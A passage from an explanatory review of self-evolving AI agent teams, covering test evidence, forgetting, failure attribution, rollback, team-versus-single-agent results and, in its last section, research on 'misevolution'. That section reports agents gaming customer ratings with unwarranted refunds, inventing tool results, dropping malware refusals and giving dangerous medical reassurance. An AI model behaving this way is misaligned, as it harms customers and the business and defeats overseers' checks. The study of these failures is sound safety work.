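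Few agent teams have 2,000 test cases with known answers. The shop had 50 old refund requests. Even if a new workflow gave a different result from the old one on five of them and was right each time, the evidence would be too weak for PACE, or even for the first and easiest test under Wu and colleagues' budget. A useless change would do as well by chance once in 32 attempts, or about 3 percent of the time. The shop needs more old cases, or it has to accept changes on weaker evidence than these methods require.

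Deploying a change can also alter the tasks a system receives. If bundle refunds become easier, more customers may return part of a bundle, and last spring's test cases will no longer represent the work. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) adds a correction for this shift to a test with a shrinking error budget, but does not prove that the combination is safe.

In a team of agents, two changes can also pass their tests separately but fail together. Suppose the refund agent learns to send only the final amount, which saves tokens. In the same week, the reviewer learns to check the agent's calculation. Each change works with the old version of the other agent, but together they leave the reviewer with no calculation to check. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, lists interacting updates among the main obstacles to reliable self-improvement, along with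 poor feedback and the need for independent validation. The shop would have to test the combination or allow only one change at a time.

### Gains on new tasks and losses on old ones

A change can also cause forgetting, which an average score can hide. Suppose the refund team learns to handle bundles and then vouchers, and the shop tests it on both after each stage. The numbers are invented.

| Version | Bundles correct | Vouchers correct | Average |
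|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| After learning bundles | 80% | 55% | 67.5% |
| After learning vouchers | 60% | 85% | 72.5% |

The average rises at each stage, but the team has lost half of what it gained on bundles. Write S(i, j) for the score on task type j after stage i, with 0 for the original system and n for the last stage. Then

gain on new tasks = S(j, j) − S(0, j)

loss on old tasks = S(j, j) − S(n, j)

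For bundles the gain is 40 points and the loss is 20. Researchers often report the loss with the opposite sign, as backward transfer, so forgetting gives a negative number. To measure it, the shop must keep some bundle cases and rerun them after every later change. A rule for accepting changes could then set a minimum gain on new requests and a maximum loss on old ones. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) also proposes a rule with two conditions, both using confidence bounds instead of raw scores.

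An agent can get worse at old tasks even if its model and instructions don't change. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more tools, written skills or specialist agents to work with at each of three to six stages, then repeated the earlier tasks unchanged. The agents still had everything they had needed before, but their performance on those tasks fell by 12.1 percent as tools accumulated, 13.8 percent with skills and 46.4 percent with specialist agents.

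The last figure looks worse than it is because, in the tests with specialist agents, the systems passed only 4 to 9 percent of tasks to begin with, so losing a few tasks makes a large relative drop. Having more tools was also not always harmful. On office tasks, an agent with every tool released so far passed 30.2 percent, compared with 26.0 percent when it had only the tools each task required.

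When Ke and colleagues let the systems learn between stages, protecting old skills sometimes made it harder to learn new ones. With a growing set of tools, the prompt optimiser GEPA improved performance on earlier tasks, but its measure of adaptation to new tasks fell to −28.5 percent on one of the two benchmarks. A designer who checks only for forgetting could therefore end up with a system that keeps its old skills but learns little.

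Other benchmarks test whether an agent can use what it learned much earlier. *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (Cai, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces StuLife, which simulates a student's time at university. The agent learns the rules, chooses courses, finds its way around campus, joins clubs and sits exams. Earlier choices affect later options, and the agent has to keep appointments without reminders. The best model at the time, GPT-5, scored 17.9 out of 100. Cai and colleagues attribute the low scores to poor long-term memory and a lack of initiative, and found that better prompts and added memory helped somewhat. The score is more than a year old and probably understates what current models can do. To fix an agent, designers also need to know whether it forgot the time of a lecture, never learned it, or knew it and did nothing, and a single total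 doesn't show this.

### Finding the agent and the step that failed

If a change made things worse, somebody has to find where the fault began, which is hard in a team of agents even when nothing has changed. Qi and colleagues describe how a made-up fact or a message to the wrong agent can pass through several rounds of work, and the final failure may look nothing like the original error. For example, the refund agent might misread an order before the reviewer approves the amount and the router closes the case. The first visible sign of trouble may then be a complaint about the router's closing message.

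*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures into 14 kinds in three groups: faults in the system's design, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. This taxonomy, called MAST, helps people describe what went wrong, but a label such as "inadequate checking" doesn't identify the message where the failure began.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of failure records from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best automated method for naming the agent was right 53.5 percent of the time, and the best for naming the step was right only 14.2 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but at these accuracies,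 a system that automatically rewrote the step it identified as decisive would usually rewrite the wrong one. It would need to test the repair as carefully as any other change.

By 2026 there were enough methods for Qi and colleagues to sort them into data-driven, constraint-guided and causal families. They add that the design of a team of agents determines which failures anyone can observe. For example, if the refund agent and the reviewer exchange only final amounts, no one can tell from the log which of them misread the bundle.

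Decisive steps are harder to identify once a system changes itself. To check whether correcting a step would have saved the task, an investigator has to rerun the task from that point with the same team. Suppose a customer complains in September about a refund from June. The refund agent has since rewritten its prompt, the reviewer has new notes, and both run on a newer model. The current team may get the refund right in a rerun, but that shows only that it wouldn't make the mistake now. It may also fail for a new reason. To investigate, the shop needs the June versions of everything, including the notes the agents retrieved for that request. Even then, it may need several reruns because language models can answer differently each time.

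The cause may also lie outside the failed task, in an old note that the refund agent applied correctly. Each record therefore needs links to the cases and records it was based on, and each task log needs the version number of every component involved.

### Returning to an earlier version

The simplest remedy for a bad change is rollback, which returns the system to an earlier saved version. For a fixed pipeline, this usually means reinstalling the previous release, but in an adaptive team, several parts may have changed since that version was saved, at different times and partly in response to one another.

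| Part | What to save | What can go wrong if only this part goes back |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The full text, and which model it was written for | The old wording may not suit the new model |
| Memory | Every record, with its author, date and sources | Other agents may hold copies or summaries |
| Tools | The code, permissions and settings | Newer prompts may call functions that no longer exist |
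| Workflow | The roles, connections and review rules | Messages may go to an agent that has been retired |
| Weights | The complete set for each model | Notes written by the newer model remain in memory |

Saved versions are more useful with a record of which ones worked together. Otherwise the shop may restore the refund agent from March and the reviewer from May, which have never been used or tested together.

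A lesson is harder to undo once other agents have copied it. Suppose the refund agent wrongly concludes that it should pay the full list price whenever a customer complains twice. It stores the rule and mentions it in a message. The reviewer saves a version in its own notes, and the router starts marking repeat complaints as urgent full refunds. A clerk notices and restores the refund agent's memory from the day before the mistake. The next time a customer complains twice, the router asks for a full refund, the reviewer approves it, and the refund agent learns the rule again because the case appears to have succeeded.

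Links between records would let the shop find and delete every note derived from the bad one. But agents paraphrase, and a lesson that reached the reviewer in conversation may have no link to its source. If anyone has trained a model on the affected cases, there's no separate note to delete, and the reliable fix is to restore the earlier weights, which also discards everything else the model has learned since.

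Restoring the whole team to one earlier saved state removes all the copies inside it. It also removes whatever the team learned afterwards, including a legitimate change in refund policy. The longer the problem goes unnoticed, the more learning is lost. Suppose a change lowers the share of correct refunds from 90 to 85 percent. The shop has to check about 250 refunds to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. At 2,000 refunds a month, that takes four days if a clerk checks every refund and more than five weeks if the clerk checks one in ten. During those weeks, the other agents keep learning from the bad refunds.

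Undoing a change should never reset certain records. If the system restores its earlier count of past tests along with its earlier prompts, it regains an error budget it has already used and can retry a failed change until it passes by chance. Wu and colleagues require the count to persist across restarts for this reason. The system should also keep its log of which held-out cases it has used and its record of the failure, because without that record the restored team may propose the same change again.

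Rollback also doesn't undo what the system has already done in the outside world. The shop can recover its old prompts in minutes, but it has already paid the wrong refunds and told customers they were correct. Wu and colleagues add that restoring a checkpoint doesn't bring back the resources used in the meantime, or the improvements the system might have found had it taken a different path.

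## Do adaptive systems outperform fixed ones?

Testing every change and storing old versions costs money, so an adaptive system has to outperform a fixed one by enough to pay for it. Whether it does depends on three separate comparisons:

- a team of agents against a single agent
- agents that choose their own roles against agents with assigned roles
- a system that learns from task to task against one that starts each task afresh

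Researchers sometimes use evidence about one of these questions to support a claim about another. Fang and colleagues, for example, cite studies in which a single well-prompted model matched complex teams on reasoning tests. They write that this finding, together with the cost of building teams by hand, has driven work on self-evolving teams. But a designer could just as reasonably respond to the finding by using a single agent. Similarly, a shop that finds three agents handle refunds better than one still doesn't know whether those agents should rewrite their own roles.

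### A team or a single agent?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without checking them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another, and a hybrid team combines an orchestrator with direct messages between agents. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks with the same prompts and tools, making 260 combinations in all.

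| Type of task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
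| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

On average, using a team made almost no difference (a relative loss of 0.3 percent), but individual effects ranged from a gain of 80.8 percent to a loss of 70 percent. Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read the news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting an item is a short chain of steps: look up the recipe, move the materials, craft. The teams gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although any agent could check both instantly, and then spent their budget on messages about them. *ABSTRAL* (2026), which tested a program that designs teams, reports the same pattern. Its teams hit their turn limit on 66 percent of tasks and beat a single agent only when the task split into parallel parts.

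Kim and colleagues measure coordination overhead in turns, each an exchange of reasoning and response. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, an independent team 11.4, a decentralised team 26.1, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3, so teams took 58 to 515 percent more turns than the single agent. The number of turns also grows faster than the number of agents, and their fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for ten agents. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, but total token use kept rising as teams grew.

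The comparison may have favoured the teams. Kim and colleagues report that every design had the same total token budget, but some of their other figures imply that centralised teams used about three times as many tokens as single agents. The two had almost equal overall success rates, 46.3 and 46.6 percent, yet the teams had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. Some of the teams' gain on financial analysis may therefore come from extra computation.

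The paper's figures for error amplification are also easy to misread. They are 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, but they don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The researchers estimate them from execution logs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. For failed tasks, they use

share of tasks that the team fails / share of tasks that a single agent fails

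which comes to only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams failed 63.0 percent of tasks overall and single agents 53.4 percent, a factor of 1.18. Having an orchestrator check the work does seem to help, but by much less than the larger figures suggest.

The most robust pattern in the data is that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45 percent of the tasks. Office work is an exception, where decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent that already solved 62.9 percent. If the pattern holds, better models will make teams less useful for any given type of task, though people may give the models harder tasks.

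Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models on web research. GPT-5.2 solved 45 percent of the tasks alone and 48 percent in its best team. Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36 to 50 percent and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34 to 48. Picking the best of four teams after seeing the results overstates the benefit of teams, but a 14-point gain with both Gemini models is unlikely to be due to luck alone. The researchers had fitted a formula that correctly predicted the best design for 87 percent of held-out combinations of the older models. For each of the newer models, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best, but another design did better.

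### One agent playing every role

In most teams, all the agents run on the same model and differ only in their prompts and tools. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single agent could do the work of such a team by playing each role in turn within one conversation. In the shop, a program would add the refund agent's instructions, wait for a proposal, add the reviewer's instructions, and so on. The computer can reuse its calculations for the earlier text, a technique called KV caching, instead of repeating them for each agent.

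Xu and colleagues ran workflows designed by AFlow with GPT-4o mini, both as a team of agents and as a single agent. Averaged over six benchmarks, the team scored 78.9 and the single agent 77.7. The single agent's estimated cost, assuming ideal caching, was about two-thirds of the team's. Its largest loss was on questions that combine facts from several documents, where it scored 68.4 and the team 72.1. With workflows from the researchers' own search method, which also penalises cost, the single agent scored 0.4 points higher than the team. When they measured running times with a small Qwen model, the single agent was about as fast as the team.

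Much of a uniform team's benefit therefore comes from dividing the task into steps, which one agent can also do. A single agent can't imitate a team of different models this way, but mixing models has not clearly helped either. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Compared with teams made up only of the strong model, the centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average, and the decentralised ones scored 2.0 points higher. Besides any effect on accuracy, separating roles also keeps their permissions apart. If one agent acted as both refund agent and reviewer, it would need the permissions of both, and the shop would lose the barrier between proposing a payment and releasing it.

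Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more strictly by giving a single agent and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. On questions that require linking several facts, the single agent matched or beat the teams at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 percent and the best team 38.0 percent.

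They explain the result with information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that a team derives from C. The data processing inequality then gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary of an order can lose details that the reviewer needs, but it can't contain more about the order than the order does. The argument assumes that the agent makes perfect use of everything it reads. Real models often get worse as the text grows longer, and Tran and Kiela found that teams became competitive when they degraded the single agent's context.

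Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, turn this trade-off into a calculation. If εₜ is the chance of failing at step t, a task with L steps succeeds with probability

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − ε_L)

A single agent's ε rises with each step because the agent carries all its earlier work along. A team can pass the task to a fresh agent every few steps, which brings ε back down but loses some information at each handoff. In the paper's illustrative example, each handoff multiplies the chance of success by 0.98. One agent would complete a six-step task about 92 percent of the time, and a handoff after step five would lower this to 91 percent. On a 20-step task, one agent would succeed 57 percent of the time and a chain of four agents 71 percent.

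Anchan and Sen then measured both effects for one model reconciling a ledger, and predicted that handoffs would help on tasks longer than ten steps. The chain of agents did better than a single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but they didn't test tasks shorter than 20 steps. The gain comes from the fresh context, and a single agent could get some of it by replacing its old history with a summary.

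*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) extends the comparison to automatically designed teams, including those from AFlow and ADAS. The baseline is self-consistency, in which one model answers a question several times and a program takes the most common answer. As Anchan and Sen summarise the results, self-consistency beat six automated frameworks in almost every test, often at less than a tenth of the cost. GPT-5 agents all agreed immediately in more than 90 percent of cases, so they had little to discuss. The design programs often produced self-consistency under a more complicated name. But on one long-context task where the automated frameworks failed, a division of labour designed by a human expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5.

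### Chosen or assigned roles?

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) tested how much freedom agents should have to organise themselves. The experiments covered eight models, teams of 4 to 256 agents, and eight protocols for coordinating the work. The paper gives detailed results for four of the protocols. In the pilot, eight GPT-4.1 mini agents used each of these four.

| Protocol | How agents get their roles | What they see first | Pilot score |
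|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns them | The coordinator's plan | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Each agent chooses, in a fixed order | The finished work of all earlier agents | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | All announce a role, then choose | The other agents' intentions | 0.510 |
| Shared | All choose at once | Roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 |

A separate language model rated each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness. Each score is the sum of the four ratings divided by 16, so it can't fall below 0.25.

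In the main comparison, teams of 16 agents worked on projects with several dependent phases, such as planning a change to a company's security system. The Sequential protocol scored higher than the Coordinator protocol with all three models, each tested on 120 tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the scores were 0.875 and 0.767, a difference of 1.7 points out of 16. They were 0.829 and 0.738 with DeepSeek v3.2, and 0.800 and 0.713 with GLM-5.

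Dochkina attributes the result to giving agents a fixed order but letting them choose their roles. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of choosing roles from the effect of having more information, because each agent in the Sequential protocol reads the finished work of the agents before it, while the Coordinator's agents work in parallel without seeing one another's results. None of the four protocols combines a fixed order with assigned roles, which would show whether choosing roles mattered. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) criticises comparisons of flat and hierarchical teams for a similar reason. Most of them change an entire framework at once, and the direct evidence is contradictory.

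Dochkina also left out a single-agent baseline. In the Sequential protocol, 16 copies of one model take turns adding to the same piece of work, which is similar to one agent playing several roles in a conversation. Given the results of Xu and colleagues, a single agent with the same budget might have done as well.

A separate test compared free choice of roles with fixed roles in teams of eight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher with free choice (0.594 against 0.574), while the weaker GLM-5 scored higher with fixed roles (0.574 against 0.519). Dochkina concludes that self-organisation helps only models above some threshold of capability. Two models are weak evidence for that, especially as GLM-5 gained 12 percent from the Sequential protocol, where it also chose its own roles.

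As further support, the paper compares two experiments. Claude scored 0.689 with structured networks and fixed roles, and 0.875 under the Sequential protocol. But DeepSeek's score fell from 0.978 with the structured networks to 0.829 under Sequential. The experiments differed in their tasks and team sizes, so neither change is good evidence about the effect of freedom.

The results for very large teams are less impressive than their quality scores alone suggest. Quality was stable between 64 agents (0.964) and 256 (0.967), but these runs used the easiest tasks, where scores were already near the maximum. About 45 percent of the 256 agents chose to do nothing. Dochkina describes the scaling as sub-linear, but reports that the 256-agent teams cost 4.6 times as much as the 64-agent teams, with only four times as many agents. A customer would also have to wait while the agents in a Sequential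 team worked one at a time.

Dochkina acknowledges several other limits. The tasks were created for the experiment, and language models judged all the results. Such judges may prefer longer answers, which could favour a protocol that lets every agent add to what the others wrote. The paper also has a single author, so independent replication would be valuable.

The Sequential agents organised themselves afresh for each task and did not learn from one task to the next. In ten tasks, 16 Claude agents invented 115 different roles, so no agent built up experience as, say, a specialist in bundles. The Shared protocol gave agents the history of roles from earlier tasks, and it had the lowest score in the pilot. This doesn't prove that the history was harmful, because the agents also chose their roles simultaneously, without seeing one another's choices, and often duplicated one another. Broadcast,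 which used announced intentions instead of role history, scored only 0.007 higher than Shared.

### Learning or starting afresh?

The methods that carry something from one task to the next provide more direct evidence about learning. Their results vary widely.

| What changed | Difference in score | Compared with | Length or cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team's memory (LLMA-Mem) | −0.6 to +5.9 points | The same team without memory | 100 tasks per environment |
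| One agent's stored strategies (ReasoningBank) | +4.6 and +8.3 points | The same agent without memory | 684 tasks |
| Notes that GPT-5.5 managed itself | −10 points at the end | GPT-5.5 without notes | 400 steps |
| Code around the model, revised on practice tasks | 0.0 points on average | The original code | 45 practice tasks |
| An agent's own code (Darwin Gödel Machine) | +30 points | A basic starting agent | 80 rounds, about two weeks |
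| Code evolved by a group (Group-Evolving Agents) | +14.3 points | Another self-modifying system | About $13,000 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine made the largest gain, but it started from a crude agent, and an engineer could have added some of the features it later developed. It would be better to compare an adaptive system with the best fixed system that people can build with the same model and budget. Group-Evolving Agents nearly matched a human-designed agent, but that agent ran on a different model.

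When researchers added memory to a reasonably capable agent or team, most gains were only a few points, and they may not last. GPT-5.5's notes helped at first but hurt later, so an experiment that ended at the peak would have shown only the improvement.

Costs are harder to compare. Wu and colleagues report that LLMA-Mem uses fewer tokens than two other memory systems, but that comparison doesn't show how much memory adds to the cost of running a team. For automated workflow design, El and colleagues found that the search never recovered its cost on two of four benchmarks.

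These experiments also don't show whether a team gains more from learning than a single agent does. That would require four results on the same tasks:

(learning team − fixed team) − (learning single agent − fixed single agent)

A positive result would mean that learning helps the team more than it helps a single agent. Wu and colleagues did not test a single agent without memory, so their experiments do not provide all four results needed for this comparison.

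Experience from deployment doesn't settle the question either. Most of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had chosen predefined workflows, but that is evidence of what engineers trust, and the study did not compare fixed and adaptive systems on the same work. Anthropic has described how it built a multi-agent research system, and according to Tran and Kiela, it argues that much of the apparent advantage of such systems comes from extra computation. That argument has no bearing on whether a team of agents should learn.

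### A fair test

The shop could run all four versions side by side and assign each new request to one of them at random. Every version would then get the same mix of requests, and none could have seen them before. The shop should also rerun some older cases regularly to check for forgetting.

The adaptive and fixed systems should have equal budgets. The adaptive system's budget should cover the tokens used to answer customers and everything it uses for learning, including failed candidates, tests and the clerk's time spent on corrections. The fixed versions' budget should include maintenance, because engineers normally update a fixed pipeline when a policy changes, and a pipeline that nobody updates is not a realistic alternative to an adaptive system.

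The single agent should have the same model, tools and total budget as the team. It should be free to use that budget differently, such as by answering several times and taking the most common answer, or by summarising its history when the conversation grows long. Otherwise a team could win only because it had more attempts or a fresher context.

Such a test would take months. Suppose a fixed version handles 90 percent of refunds correctly and a learning version 92 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the shop needs about 3,200 requests for each version. With four versions and 2,000 refunds a month, that takes more than six months. Each learning version would also receive feedback on only a quarter of the requests, so it might improve more slowly than if it handled them all. And because the learning versions keep changing,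 the shop would need to compare results month by month, since an average over the whole period could hide an early gain that later disappeared.

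## Does safe behaviour survive when an agent changes itself?

A change can make an agent better at its job and also more willing to do harm. A test that measures only job performance, such as refund accuracy, would miss the increased willingness to do harm.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for this problem in all four parts the update rule can change: the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow. They named it misevolution. The table shows four of their systems, each of which improved at its work and became less safe.

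| System | What changed | Work, before and after | Safety, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero (a small coding model) | Weights | Solved 54.0%, then 72.6% of mathematics problems | Refused 31.3%, then 0.6% of malware requests |
| SEAgent (operates a computer) | Weights | Completed 13.0%, then 40.5% of tasks in a code editor | Completed an unsafe action in 39.5%, then 55.3% of risky tasks |
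| SE-Agent (repairs software) | Memory | Solved 46.0%, then 60.0% of software problems | Refused 99.4%, then 54.4% of malware requests |
| AFlow (searches for workflows) | Workflow | Solved 81.6%, then 93.3% of programming problems | Refused 36.3%, then 5.6% of malware requests |

The malware requests come from RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 instructions to write malicious code such as viruses and ransomware. None of the four systems practised on harmful requests, and no attacker interfered with them.

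### Training on harmless tasks

Shao and colleagues tested four Qwen models before and after Absolute Zero trained them on coding tasks they had invented. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. All four models also lost 5.7 to 9.4 points on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000 questions, and this consistency makes chance a less likely explanation. When the researchers repeated the training on two models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over the 200 steps.

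The invented tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. To find out why safety declined, Shao and colleagues took the tasks one model had solved correctly and used them for ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The model's answers were safe 70.5 percent of the time before any training, 63.5 percent after reinforcement learning and 52.25 percent after fine-tuning. They suspect "optimization pressure", but the result mainly shows that the decline isn't specific to reinforcement learning. It also fits earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened a model's safety training.

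After its self-training, SEAgent carried out some unsafe requests it had previously refused, such as inserting a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media. On tasks involving phishing websites, its rate of unsafe actions rose from 18.2 to 71.4 percent. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill, since an agent that can't operate a program can't finish an unsafe task in it. But skill doesn't explain why the agent stopped refusing, and it also showed unsafe intentions more often in most categories.

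The researchers then briefly gave one Absolute Zero model safety training on 1,000 pairs of answers. Its share of safe answers on HarmBench rose from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, close to the original 64.0 percent. The gain is 13 answers out of 400, so it could be chance. The safety training also needs outside data and human supervision, and a system that keeps training itself would probably need it repeatedly.

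### Remembering what worked

SE-Agent's model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, stayed frozen. The agent worked through 50 software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had succeeded. The researchers then put those strategies in the prompt and gave the agent the 160 malware requests. It refused 87 of them, compared with 159 without the strategies, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. In the remaining quarter of cases with the strategies, the agent neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack.

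The new prompt contained the strategies and also told the agent to learn from past successes, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the memories from the effect of that instruction. When the researchers instead told the agent that its memories were only for reference and that it had to decide for itself, refusals rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent and attack success fell to 13.1 percent. This recovered little more than a quarter of the lost refusals. The agent still solved 60 percent of its software problems, so the new wording didn't reduce its performance.

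Memory may also make agents more likely to invent results. The researchers gave agents 30 tasks that required a tool, then disabled the tool. GPT-4.1 made up a result in 21 cases with a memory of past plans and 18 without it, and Qwen3-Coder did so in 22 and 19. This evidence is weak because the difference is only three cases per model.

### One highly rated refund

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. It usually arises in training, but an agent with memory can learn to do it after deployment.

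Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. One copy of Qwen2.5-72B played the agent and another played the customers. After each reply, a simulated customer rated the agent, and the rating went into the agent's memory. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on the same ten requests. Its behaviour remained stable until round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. The logs show that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

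The shop's team could learn the same lesson, because a memory system such as LLMA-Mem would count a delighted customer as a success even if the shop had lost $80.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. There were only ten test requests, so each answer moves the unsafe rate by ten percentage points. The researchers also inferred the cause from the logs. They could test it by deleting the memory of that refund and rerunning the later rounds. The feedback may also have been unnatural. The rating instructions printed in the paper describe a drone buyer who gives high marks only to a seller who lies about the product. If the refund test used similar instructions, the ratings encouraged bad behaviour from the start.

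In a larger experiment, the researchers wrote the memories by hand for 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained three past successes and three past failures, arranged so that a harmful shortcut had the better record. In one case, a user says they have been shot in the chest and asks whether to go to hospital. Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured the user and suggested deep breathing, which had pleased earlier users. Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call the emergency services, although such advice had received low ratings.

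Without the memories, none of the seven models behaved unsafely. With them, in one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro responded unsafely in 39 of the 40 cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 23 and GPT-5 in 14. On average, the seven models chose the harmful shortcut in more than 60 percent of cases, but GPT-5 did so in 35 percent, although Shao and colleagues list it among the leading models that exceeded 60 percent. Telling the models to treat memories as references lowered the average unsafe rate from 71.8 to 51.4 percent.

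This experiment shows that a biased memory can mislead a capable model, but it can't show how often an agent would build up such a memory from real customers.

### Tools with hidden flaws

Shao and colleagues used 25 pairs of similar tasks to test tools that agents make themselves. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a reusable tool, such as a program that unpacks an archive into a folder. The second contained a hidden danger. For example, the next archive might include a file whose path leads outside the folder, so a program that doesn't check paths would overwrite part of the operating system.

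Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 percent of trials, ranging from 56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 percent for GPT-4o. In about half of the unsafe trials, the saved tool contained the flaw. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. An agent that wrote new code for the second task might well make the same mistakes, so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the danger comes from reuse.

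Another example shows more clearly how reuse can make an adequate tool unsafe. An agent wrote a tool that removed names and telephone numbers from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. Shao and colleagues propose scanning every new tool for vulnerabilities and having a second model check it again in each new setting, but they did not test this.

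The researchers also tested tools built from outside code. They hid malicious code in eight popular software projects, producing 371 altered versions, and asked models to package each one as a tool. Qwen3-235B refused the most, but still only 7.28 percent of them, and GPT-4o refused one.

These rates were low partly because the researchers told the models to read mainly the project's description and use the code only for reference. When the researchers asked for an explicit safety check, Qwen3-235B refused 69.0 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 68.5 percent. So the models could detect much of the malicious code but didn't check for it unless asked. Even with the check, Qwen3-235B packaged 115 dangerous projects. To judge whether the check is practical, a designer would also need to know how many harmless projects it makes a model reject.

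This last test differs from the others because it involves an attacker. Searching for new tools exposes an adaptive agent to attacks that an agent with a fixed set of tools would avoid.

### A harmless-looking workflow

AFlow started with a single call to Qwen2.5-72B. After 20 rounds on programming problems, its best workflow made three separate attempts at each problem and used an "ensemble" step to choose among them. This workflow refused only 9 of the 160 malware requests, compared with 58 for the single call, though nothing in its design looks dangerous. The attack success rate rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent.

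Shao and colleagues traced the change to the ensemble step, which tended to choose the most detailed answer. In one case, it chose a program that really communicated with an attacker's server over one that only simulated this by printing a message. A more complete answer is usually better when the task is a programming problem, but usually more harmful when it is a malware request.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each attempt has a 36.3 percent chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, and the last step always prefers an answer to a refusal. The team then refuses only if all three attempts do:

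0.363³ ≈ 0.048

or about 5 percent of the time, close to the 5.6 percent that the researchers observed. But three attempts by one model at the same request are likely to agree, so the calculation probably exaggerates the effect. The new workflow's prompts may have contributed too.

When the researchers told the ensemble step to avoid unsafe answers, refusals rose from 5.6 to 13.1 percent and attack success fell to 77.5 percent. They describe this as a patch, because someone had to find the faulty step first. The next search could produce a different workflow with a different fault.

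They also gave the same model a memory and concluded that workflow changes did more damage, but the ranking depends on the measure. Attack success rose more with the new workflow (28.7 points, against 21.9 with memory), while refusals fell slightly more with memory (34.4 points, against 30.7 with the new workflow).

### Repeating the tests on newer models

Language models judged most of these results, which could have introduced errors, but human reviewers largely agreed with the judgments that Shao and colleagues checked. In the test with handwritten memories, the reviewers disagreed with at most two of the 40 judgments per model. The age of the models is a larger concern, since the newest in the original study date from 2025.

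*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. At least three of the researchers had also worked on the original study, so this was not an independent replication. The table shows the average share of unsafe responses in the memory test. The "reminder" is a safety instruction in the prompt.

| Type of request | No memory | With memory | With memory and a reminder |
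|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Memory had a large effect in every field, and the reminder removed only part of it. For two models, the reminder made the sales responses worse. The sales results are harder to interpret because 10 of the 11 models gave unsafe responses in 40 to 80 percent of those cases even without memory, while no model did in the original study. The newer models may mislead customers more readily, or the cases or the judging may have changed.

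Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe response in any of the 40 cases, with or without memory, while its predecessor failed in more than half of them. A biased memory therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent unsafe, though the experiment doesn't show why the two models differed.

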